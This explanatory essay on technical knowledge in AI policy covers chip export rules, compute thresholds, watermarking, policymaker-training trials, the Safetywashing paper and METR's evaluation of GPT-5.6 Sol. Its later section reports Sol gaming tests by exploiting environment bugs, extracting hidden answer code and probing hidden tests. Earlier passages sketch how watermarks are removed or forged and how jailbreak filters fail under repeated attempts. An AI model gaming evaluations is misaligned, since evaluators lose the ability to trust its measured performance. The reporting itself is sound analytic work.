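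The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to chips with a combined score above 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s or H200s, which fits the H200's score of 15,800.

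The limit applies to one data centre, or to several that share computing resources or workloads (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). On that description, a company might be able to rent 700 chips at each of five unconnected sites without reaching the limit. It could not use the chips together to train one large model, but it could run copies of a finished model at all five sites. It is too early to say whether this will become another A800, and the Bureau is taking comments until January 2027.

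### Thresholds for training compute

The EU and several US states want to put extra duties on the most capable AI models, but there is no agreed way to measure a model's capability before its developer has finished and tested it. Training compute, the total number of calculations used in training, is a convenient substitute because a developer can estimate it in advance.

The estimate needs only the number of parameters (the model's weights) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model first makes a prediction. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how to reduce the error. It has to calculate how the error depends on each layer's inputs, which takes another 2 operations per parameter, and how it depends on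 the parameters themselves, which takes 2 more. The total is 6:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. For one with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, it gives about 3.8 × 10^25. Meta released two models of roughly these sizes in 2024.

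The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Only the larger of Meta's two models is above this threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and both Meta models are below it. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

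The formula is simple, but it is easy to put the wrong parameter count into it. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct estimate is about 3.3 × 10^24, or a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, far above the threshold. Somebody with reading fluency would find the 37 billion figure in the first paragraph of DeepSeek's report and know why it matters, while somebody with only conceptual literacy could easily get the model's legal position wrong.

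DeepSeek's own tests put the model close to the leading American systems of the time. This shows a more basic weakness of the measure, which is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a big one, so that much of the computing behind its abilities took place in another model's training. (The European Commission's 2025 guidelines count the computing used to generate training data in some cases, which partly deals with this.)

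Training compute also leaves out the computation used to run a model. Producing one token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10^14 operations. If the model works through 100,000 tokens before answering, it uses about a hundred times as many operations, and its answer to a difficult question may be much better. The training compute is 6.3 × 10^24 operations in both cases.

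### Did the drafters get the thresholds wrong?

Most of these weaknesses were already known. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, not as the only basis for deciding what a developer must do. Sara Hooker (2024) was more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

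The AI Act comes fairly close to Heim and Koessler's advice. A developer whose model is above the 10^25 threshold can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. The Commission can also change the threshold, which the drafters evidently expected to become outdated. They chose it while France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding rules for such models, so it was partly a political compromise over how many companies to cover. A model that falls below it is therefore not always evidence of a technical failure.

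A better compute threshold would probably not have saved California's SB 1047. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, he objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That is a reasonable criticism of a compute threshold, but a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The main differences were that SB 53 requires published safety plans and incident reports, without SB 1047's broader liability provisions, and that it faced less opposition from the industry.

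### What can a watermark do?

How well a watermark works depends on the kind of content and on whether anybody is trying to remove the mark.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a way to watermark text. Before the model picks each token, a program uses a secret key and the preceding token to put a random half of the vocabulary on a "green" list. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green token. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

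In 200 tokens of human writing, about 100 will be green by chance. Human writing would reach 140 by luck less than once in ten million texts, so a text with that count is almost certainly watermarked. If a student then rewrites parts of it, the count might fall to 120. Human writing reaches 120 by luck about once in every 350 texts, so a university that treated 120 as proof would wrongly accuse nearly 3,000 people for every million human-written essays. The method also works poorly on short factual answers and some computer code, where the model has little choice about the next token.

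Watermarks in images and audio survive ordinary editing better because there is more room to hide them. But Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, removed several kinds by adding random noise to a picture and having an image model clean it up, which left the picture looking much the same. Removal can be even easier when developers publish a model's weights and code. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez and colleagues, 2023) points out that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its watermark by deleting one line of code. The paper proposes building the watermark into the model itself, which makes it harder, but not impossible, to remove.

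Attackers can also forge marks. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) spent less than $50 querying a watermarked text model and could then imitate its mark or remove it, each more than 80% of the time. Current methods can therefore identify much of the unaltered output from cooperating companies, but they cannot show that an unmarked picture is real, and they are weak against the people officials worry about most in an election.

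### What the watermarking laws require

The EU's AI Act allows for technical limits, which critics sometimes overlook. It requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that machines can detect it, and the marking must be robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". This duty began to apply in August 2026, with a few months' grace for systems already on the market.

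California's SB 942, which also took effect that month, requires large providers to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not text, and to offer a free detection tool. China has required labels in the metadata of AI-generated files since September 2025, but only encourages watermarks in the content itself. Metadata is easy to add, but a screenshot removes it.

Someone involved in these laws clearly knew about the limits or asked someone who did. But the EU's phrase "technically feasible" shifts the difficult question from legislators to the people who write codes of practice and enforce the law. They will need a good understanding of the research to decide what error rate is acceptable for text, and a provider with a weak watermark can argue that nothing better exists.

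So far the clearer problem is that companies don't use the marking methods they have. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch et al., 2025) examined 50 popular image generators and found that only a minority marked their images adequately. This was not illegal, because the EU duty did not yet apply, but it suggests that enforcement will matter at least as much as better watermarks. The light reading that Jamie B recommends would be enough to keep an adviser from promising a minister that watermarks will stop deepfakes.

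### What hand-picked cases cannot show

The A800 is well known partly because it is a useful example for people who think policy needs more technical knowledge. The news doesn't cover a rule that worked because a staffer noticed a bad definition in the second draft, or a proposal that officials quietly dropped after an engineer explained why it would fail. Three well-documented cases therefore cannot show how often technical errors spoil AI rules, or how often technical knowledge has prevented such errors.

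The effect of a better first draft is also uncertain. If the Bureau had left out link speed in 2022, Nvidia would presumably have designed something like the H20 a year earlier. The gain would have been about a year without sales of the A800 and H800. That could have mattered a great deal, since DeepSeek used H800s, but it is a much smaller gain than making an ineffective rule work.

The cases are even weaker as evidence about what an individual should study. One hardware engineer with enough time and a willingness to object might have fixed the 2022 rule, even if the other people working on it had known no more than they did. Most of the useful knowledge in the chip case was not about machine learning. Levin's argument is stronger for compute thresholds and watermarks, where reading fluency helps people avoid specific mistakes, but even there any official could have asked for a summary of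 the published research.

A fairer test would cover every AI rule that a group of governments adopted over a few years, including the dull ones. Specialists would look for technical faults in each rule without knowing how it turned out, and other researchers would separately record whether it worked.

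## Does technical training change how officials decide?

An experiment could show more directly whether technical knowledge improves decisions. Researchers would teach machine learning to randomly chosen officials and compare their later decisions with those of colleagues who had not taken the course. Random selection matters because officials who sign up for a technical course are probably already keener on evidence. The closest well-documented trial taught statistics instead of machine learning. Research on knowledge of AI has mostly compared people who already differed in how much they knew.

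### Econometrics lessons in Pakistan

Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, worked with about 200 people who had just entered Pakistan's civil service. The researchers call them deputy ministers, but they were career officials who had won their places in an exam that some 15,000 people take each year. (The World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* describes them as senior, which seems to be a mistake.)

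In October 2020 the officials chose between two books. *Mastering 'Metrics* is an undergraduate introduction to econometrics, the statistics economists use to work out whether one thing causes another. *Mindsight*, a self-help book, served as the placebo. A lottery then gave people who chose the econometrics book a 60% chance of receiving it, and people who chose the self-help book an 85% chance of receiving that. The econometrics group therefore had a larger share of people who had chosen that book, so the researchers adjusted their results for each person's original choice.

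Each participant wrote two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising the book chapter by chapter and one applying it to their job. The grades went on their permanent records, and the best essays won vouchers worth up to $150. In March 2021 each group watched a half-hour lecture by an author of its book, heard the winners present their essays, and discussed how to use the ideas at work. The whole programme involved much less study than the few months Levin originally advised.

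The econometrics group then did better in two of the training academy's regular assessments, by about 0.5 standard deviations in public policy and 0.8 in research methods. A gain of 0.8 would move an average official past nearly four fifths of the comparison group. The academy ran these assessments for its own purposes, so the officials had no reason to write what the researchers wanted to hear. However, the research methods course covered hypothesis testing and regression, so some of that gain came from remembering what they had recently studied.

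The training also changed which evidence officials said they would pay for. The econometrics group offered about 300% more public money than the placebo group for the results of a randomised trial, and less for data that showed only a correlation. Its offers for a senior official's advice did not detectably change. These were stated amounts, so they may differ from what officials would have spent.

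In May 2021 the officials had to choose between deworming pupils and installing computer labs at schools in Kuchlak, a small town in Balochistan. The researchers recommended the labs, so that anyone trying to please them would choose labs. They then showed everyone a summary of a randomised trial in which deworming had raised hourly earnings by 13% up to 20 years later. The share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80% in the econometrics group and hardly changed in the placebo group.

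Only officials who had expected deworming to raise earnings by less than 13% changed their choice. That makes sense, since the summary would have disappointed anyone who had expected a bigger effect. This pattern also makes it less likely that the officials had simply learned to approve of anything described as randomised.

### Did they judge the evidence well?

The trained officials clearly gave more weight to a randomised trial, but the experiment provides less evidence of how well they could judge one. The summary did not mention that the trial took place in Kenya. The benefit of deworming depends on how many children have worms, so a careful reader would ask whether infection was as common in Kuchlak as in the Kenyan schools.

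The summary also seems to be wrong that deworming led to up to three additional years of schooling. In the Kenyan study, the additional years were of deworming treatment. No official could have caught this without looking up the study, and one who had just learned to trust randomised trials might even have been more likely to act on the claim.

One objection to technical training is that it might make people worse colleagues, or too sure of themselves to ask for help. Mehmood and colleagues found no sign of either, but their results for teamwork and for senior officials' advice also need some care. They calculated that their sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.23 standard deviations, but a simple comparison of two groups of 100 would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or larger. Adjusting for people's backgrounds would close that gap only if those backgrounds explained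 most of the variation in scores. The study could therefore have missed a moderate loss of teamwork.

### What happened to the study afterwards

The most recent public version seems to be a set of conference slides, Mehmood, Chen and Naseer's *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (2023). The slides list a sample of 190 out of 213 officials and add a result from the officials' real jobs. A year after the training, the econometrics group was twice as likely as the placebo group to recommend funding for the policy backed by a trial, and recommended three times as much money for it. The training had no effect on policies for which the officials had seen no trial.

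This is the most important result in the study, because a budget recommendation has consequences that a survey answer does not, but it is also the result with the least public detail. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022), the trial's entry in a public registry, lists the budget requests as a main outcome and names two comparison policies, renovating schools and renovating orphanages. Researchers normally register a trial in advance so that they cannot pick the most flattering outcome later. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer registered this one in December 2022, more than a year after writing up the first results, so the entry gives little protection against that.

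The same team ran a second trial with 230 tax officers to test whether econometrics training would lead them to send more reminder letters and collect more tax. This would be a good test because the amount of tax collected doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of randomised trials. In January 2023, the data had been collected and the analysis was pending. Neither results nor an independent replication seems to have appeared since. In mid-2026, Mehmood's website did not list the econometrics paper among publications or papers under revision.

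### Training or a good briefing?

Officials without training may also respond to research if someone explains it. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments with Brazil's national association of municipalities. In the first, mayors and other local officials were willing to pay for the results of studies and changed their beliefs when they heard them. In the second, telling mayors about research on reminder letters for taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

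The Brazilian result is some evidence against the idea that officials must be able to read research before it can influence them, and it fits Locke_USA's view that policy people can get technical answers from others. The Pakistani placebo group ignored a short written summary, but the Brazilian mayors heard about a cheap policy they could adopt right away, from an organisation that represents them, so delivery may have mattered as much as training. But the researchers in Brazil had already chosen a reliable finding. An official who receives conflicting briefings from a company and a campaign group has a harder problem, which the Brazilian experiments don't address.

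Training can also raise knowledge without changing the outcome that matters. Jensen, Kumar and Poensgen (2026), in *Tax Knowledge in Equilibrium*, randomly assigned lessons about property tax to property owners and officials in Ghana. Knowledge went up and the two sides engaged more with each other, but tax payments did not change. The owners had learned, among other things, that enforcement was weaker than they thought and that they could legally pay less.

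Many evaluations of training measure only test scores. In *Training Minds, Shaping Policies* (2026), for example, officials in Latin America and the Caribbean took an online behavioural economics course. The researchers randomly assigned them to take a seven-question test before or after the course. Those tested afterwards scored 0.87 standard deviations higher, which is a large gain, but the researchers leave the effect on policy to future work.

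The evidence on AI courses for officials is weaker so far. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes a course for public servants in Brazil's Federal District, which taught the limits of generative AI and required officials to review every document the AI produced. The subtitle describes the method only as having "accompanied" productivity gains. One office that took part also had a custom AI system built for its legal work, so its output might have risen without the course. The course taught officials to write documents with AI, which is a different skill from regulating AI companies.

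*AI Education as State Capacity*, a paper based on an experiment in Pakistan, may address this question more directly. Mehmood lists it as under revision at the *Journal of Development Economics*.

### Can knowing a little about AI make people trust it too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. An official with automation bias might accept an AI system's summary of a technical report without checking it, while one with algorithm aversion might refuse to use a system that catches errors people miss.

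Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to rely on it about the right amount. They took the idea from psychological research on beginners, whose confidence can grow faster than their skill. To test it, they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries.

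Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was well tested or still in training, and whether its advice was right.

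The researchers scored each participant's "AI background" from 0 to 1. Two fifths of the score measured familiarity, such as having read about AI in the news. Another two fifths measured experience, including programming and using applications that the person recognised as AI. The last fifth came from two quiz questions, which only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered perfectly. The score therefore measures exposure to AI more than technical knowledge, and someone who often read about AI in the news could outscore someone who had taken a short course.

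According to the researchers' statistical model, people with the lowest AI background scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with more AI background, then fell to 16% for those with the highest scores.

This is weaker evidence that a little knowledge is dangerous than it seems, for several reasons. One is that 16% is the model's prediction for a perfect score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.9. At the highest scores people achieved, the published equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for people who knew nothing.

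The position of the peak is also uncertain. In the raw data, people changed their answers most often when their AI background score was about average, at roughly 0.2. In the model, which adjusts for education, age and other factors, the peak is at about 0.42, and more than three quarters of the participants scored below that. "A little knowledge" could therefore mean an average amount or considerably more than most participants had.

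A bigger problem is that the curve counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, and accepting a good correction is not automation bias. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, about what guessing would get, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

Horowitz and Kahn do have some evidence on whether the changes improved people's answers. Among people who had done badly in practice, roughly half of the changes made by those with little AI background corrected a mistake, and the other half turned a right answer into a wrong one. For those with the most AI background, nearly 70% were corrections. This suggests that AI background helped people use the advice well, and is more useful than the curve. But the researchers did not assign AI background at random, and people who program or follow AI news may be better at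 this sort of task for other reasons.

### The West Point comparison

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. On the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. Those are percentages of all the rounds counted, including ones in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for other differences, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%.

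The cadets also paid more attention than the public to the adviser's reliability. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in training. The public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. People in AI policy also need the habit of asking how well a system has been tested before relying on it.

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and about working with machines. Those lessons may not explain the results, because the two groups also differed in many other ways, some of which are in the table.

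| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Countries | United States | Nine |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 59% | 36% |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Average AI background score | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The cadets had passed a selective admissions process and learned to make decisions under pressure. They were also volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. By 2025 many students had used AI chatbots for years, which few people had done in 2022. Any of these differences could have made the cadets more careful, even without lessons on AI.

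After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for sex, age, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background, cadets still followed wrong advice less often. AI background made no detectable difference. If AI knowledge explained the cadets' advantage, participants with more of it should have done better. This suggests that something else about West Point explains the advantage, although the measure of knowledge is crude and the model used only 870 answers.

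The researchers also report that the cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice, rejecting right answers from the AI in 44.4% of rounds against the public's 45.1%. This result is doubtful. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but they counted 1,592 rounds. With 702 people playing five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four ninths of those rounds, there would be only about 1,560 rounds with any AI advice. It looks as if they included rounds where the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a person who was right the first time and kept their answer would count as rejecting good advice.

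The academy could measure the effect of its AI lessons by teaching them to half of a year group one term later than the rest, and testing all the cadets before the later group starts. The only drawback would be the short delay for that group.

### Confidence without knowledge

The British government tested its Evaluation Academy, a five-day course that prepares civil servants to teach their colleagues how to evaluate policies. It randomly put some applicants on a waiting list and compared them with those who took the course in July 2025. According to the Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy 2025* (2025), participants' confidence in delivering the training rose by about one point on a five-point scale, and they gained an average of eight contacts across government. They also did slightly better on a knowledge test, but the difference could have been due to chance.

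The participants' large rise in confidence was probably justified, even though there was little sign that they had gained new knowledge. They already knew the subject, and the course was meant to help them teach it. Practising in front of colleagues gave them good reason to feel more confident.

The trial is still a reason for caution when judging AI courses. Many organisers ask participants how confident they feel at the end, but participants could feel very confident without having learned much. Testing whether they can find the flaw in an evaluation report would be much more informative, though such a test would be harder to write.

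### How much of this applies to AI policy?

The Pakistani trial is more relevant to AI policy work than the aircraft studies. Officials in the trial had weeks to read and then made a policy choice using a research summary, much as a legislative staffer or think-tank generalist does. Identifying aircraft in seven seconds has little in common with drafting a bill over several months with lawyers and colleagues.

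Econometrics is easier to teach this way, though. Economists broadly agree that a good randomised trial is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation, and an official can use that rule for a whole career. AI safety has fewer settled rules, and the methods for testing models change quickly. The nearest equivalent might be that a low score on a dangerous-capability test means little unless the testers tried hard to get a high one. An official could learn that in an afternoon, and the Pakistani results suggest that such a lesson could change which evidence they ask for. But it would not teach them to judge how hard the testers had tried.

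The trial therefore gives some support to Levin's claim that technical knowledge improves policy, mainly for conceptual literacy and the beginnings of reading fluency. It did not compare a short course with a long one, so it gives no support to months of study. The trained officials did not seem to value their seniors' advice any less, which might reassure an employer.

Whether a little knowledge is worse than none probably depends on what people do with it. Suppose two officials receive the earlier report on the 40 hacking exercises. One has no training, knows they cannot judge the report, and might call an evaluator. The other has learned about confidence intervals and is pleased to notice that 40 exercises are too few, but misses the more serious flaw, that the testers gave the model little chance to succeed. The second official may be less likely to call an evaluator.

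That could happen, but none of these experiments shows that it happens often. The people in the middle of Horowitz and Kahn's curve changed their answers about five percentage points more often than those at the bottom, and some of the extra changes were improvements. This result is too weak to justify keeping officials away from short courses. It is a better reason for the courses to spend some time on the mistakes their graduates are likely to make.

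## Can a policy researcher tell useful safety research from research that only looks useful?

A policy researcher who reads carefully can often tell when a result does not support a claim based on it. It is much harder to tell which lines of research will reduce the risk from AI, and even safety specialists disagree about that. Levin's term "fake-useful" covers both problems.

Research that only looks useful can still be honest, and even good science. Sometimes the test measures how capable a model is instead of how safe it is. Other times researchers try a method only on the examples they designed it for, or get a result that would change if they scored failures differently. A result can also be correct but have little to do with the risk people claim it addresses.

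### When a safety score mostly measures capability

Larger models do better on most tests. If one of those tests is described as a safety test, a developer can train a larger model, report a higher score and announce a safer product without having done any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how many popular safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) allow this.

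They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They converted the models' results on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as school maths problems and exam questions, to a common scale. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted mix of scores on which the models differ most. That mix accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results, because models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

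Next, they ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. For n models with no ties, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here are five imaginary models and two imaginary safety tests, with 1 as the best rank.

| Model | Capability | Safety test A | Safety test B |
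|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| W | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 2 |

For test A, the squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Anyone who already knows how capable the models are learns very little from test A. For test B, the squared differences add up to 20 and the correlation is 0, so it measures something other than capability. What it measures might still be worthless, and Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

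They treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. The table gives some safety benchmark results, scored so that higher always means safer.

| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
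| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. For TruthfulQA, capability accounts for about two thirds (0.81²) of the variation in the models' ranks. The other third could reflect real differences in truthfulness, or noise. Where the correlation is negative, the problem got worse as models became more capable.

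A measure can mix up safety and capability without anybody intending it. This can happen with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is 90% confident in every answer and gets 90% right, while another is 60% confident and gets 60% right. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and lower is better. The first model scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and the second scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The first scores better only because it gets more answers right. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.96 between Brier scores and accuracy across language models. For a measure based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy, the correlation was 0.20.

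Research can have value despite a high correlation. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit. Ren and colleagues argue that this improvement would have happened anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that will still exist in larger models. TruthfulQA can also be a fair test when researchers compare two training methods on the same model, which keeps capability roughly constant. Ren and colleagues reply that people soon ignore such restrictions. They cite Google DeepMind, which reported one part of a bias benchmark as a safety result although the benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison.

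One of the paper's authors, Dan Hendrycks, had helped create several of the benchmarks it assessed. This doesn't seem to have made the assessment lenient, since one of his benchmarks, ETHICS, did badly.

The figures are now mostly of historical interest, since they describe models such as Llama 3 and correlations can change as developers adopt new training methods. Ren and colleagues recommended rechecking the correlations regularly and asked the creators of new safety benchmarks to publish theirs. An official who receives an impressive safety score can still ask the developer whether greater general capability alone would explain it.

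Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* uses "safety-washing" more broadly, to describe company leaders who warn that AI could be catastrophic and then present themselves as the right people to build it. Correlations can't confirm that accusation because it is about the leaders' motives.

### Easy cases and the wrong risk

A test of a defence can become less informative as models improve. Researchers designed ANLI and AdvGLUE, two sets of language questions, to fool models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. By 2024, according to Ren and colleagues, more capable models scored higher on both, so a good score was no longer much evidence that a model could resist an attacker. More capable models were not better at resisting newer jailbreaks.

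New defences can look better than they are for a similar reason. Suppose a company builds a filter against jailbreaks and reports that it blocks 98% of 500 known ones. If its engineers used those 500 to design the filter, the figure mainly shows that the filter blocks the jailbreaks it was designed to block. Outsiders might then find that it blocks 90% of new ones. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

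When a paper proposes a defence, a reader should find out whether people outside the team attacked it, whether they knew how it worked, and how many attempts they had. Being able to read technical papers is enough for this, because a good paper answers these questions in its methods section.

A result about the wrong risk can be easier to catch. Suppose a developer shows that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons, and cites this as protection in case a foreign government steals the model. A thief with the model's weights could cheaply fine-tune the refusals away, so the refusal rate is not evidence that a stolen model would be safe. A policy researcher can notice this without statistics, but needs to know the fact about fine-tuning that the policymaker in the *Techies Wanted* anecdote didn't know.

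Real cases are more debatable. Scalable oversight is research on how people could supervise AI systems that are better than they are at a task. Researchers often test their methods on difficult science questions, and Ren and colleagues object that many of these methods are just ways to get more questions right. A researcher in the field could answer that they have to test a method on questions with known answers before using it where nobody knows the answer. The dispute depends on whether success on the science questions would carry over to those cases, and a policy researcher can't settle that by reading the paper more carefully.

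### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, published three very different estimates of what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do, all from the same set of test runs, and said that none was robust.

The estimates are time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times people on software tasks, gives the model the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is:

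chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

When the task's length t equals the model's time horizon h, the chance of success is 50%. If b is 1 and a task would take a person a 40-hour week, a model with a time horizon of 11.3 hours would have about a 22% chance of completing it, and a model with a horizon of 270 hours would have about an 87% chance.

Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the instructions ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. It also put exploits into its intermediate submissions to expose a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating in Sol more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and METR's estimate depended on how it treated the cheating attempts.

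| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model completes three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers leave out the four (three out of six), and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the rule for counting cheating can change whether these tasks fall within it.

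Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so an estimate of 71 or 270 hours depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

No rule is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much honest work the model can do, but Sol might have completed some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting it as success treats breaking a test as equivalent to doing the work, though a security official might still want to know how good Sol is at getting around restrictions. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

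### What different readers would take from the Sol report

| Level | What the reader would understand | What they could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual literacy | The hours are human working time, and METR does not trust any of the three figures | Keep "270 hours" out of a minister's speech |
| Reading fluency | The interval of 5 to 40 hours assumes that cheating counts as failure, so the real uncertainty is wider | Find out what other evidence METR used |
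| Hands-on skill | How Sol cheated in particular runs, and whether the instructions made cheating more likely | Close the loopholes and run the tasks again |
| Research skill | Why this kind of test becomes less reliable as models improve | Design tasks that are harder to cheat on |

eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a time horizon is not running time. Someone below the first level would probably think the model had worked by itself for 270 hours.

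Reading fluency also helps with comparisons. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes 11.3 hours as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. But METR's interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*), so either model could be well ahead of the other.

Some of the most useful questions, such as who could have stopped the testers from publishing, require no code and hardly any statistics. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR says they were checking for confidential information and that METR did not change its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

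A policy researcher can also check what a conclusion depends on. METR concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and would not make fully automated AI research possible. Because its own time horizon estimates were unusable, METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An official could therefore still use the report's main finding, but should know that part of the evidence came from the developer.

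Policy people are likely to come across METR's work even if they never study machine learning. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip calls its chart of time horizons a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the science for governments. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are unrealistic, because a computer can score every one and none involves working with other agents. He adds that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample. He made these objections without running any code, partly by using limitations that METR had listed itself.

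Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, because unrealistic tasks can still show that one model is better than another. But he is right that a time horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean a model can do 11 hours of somebody's job.

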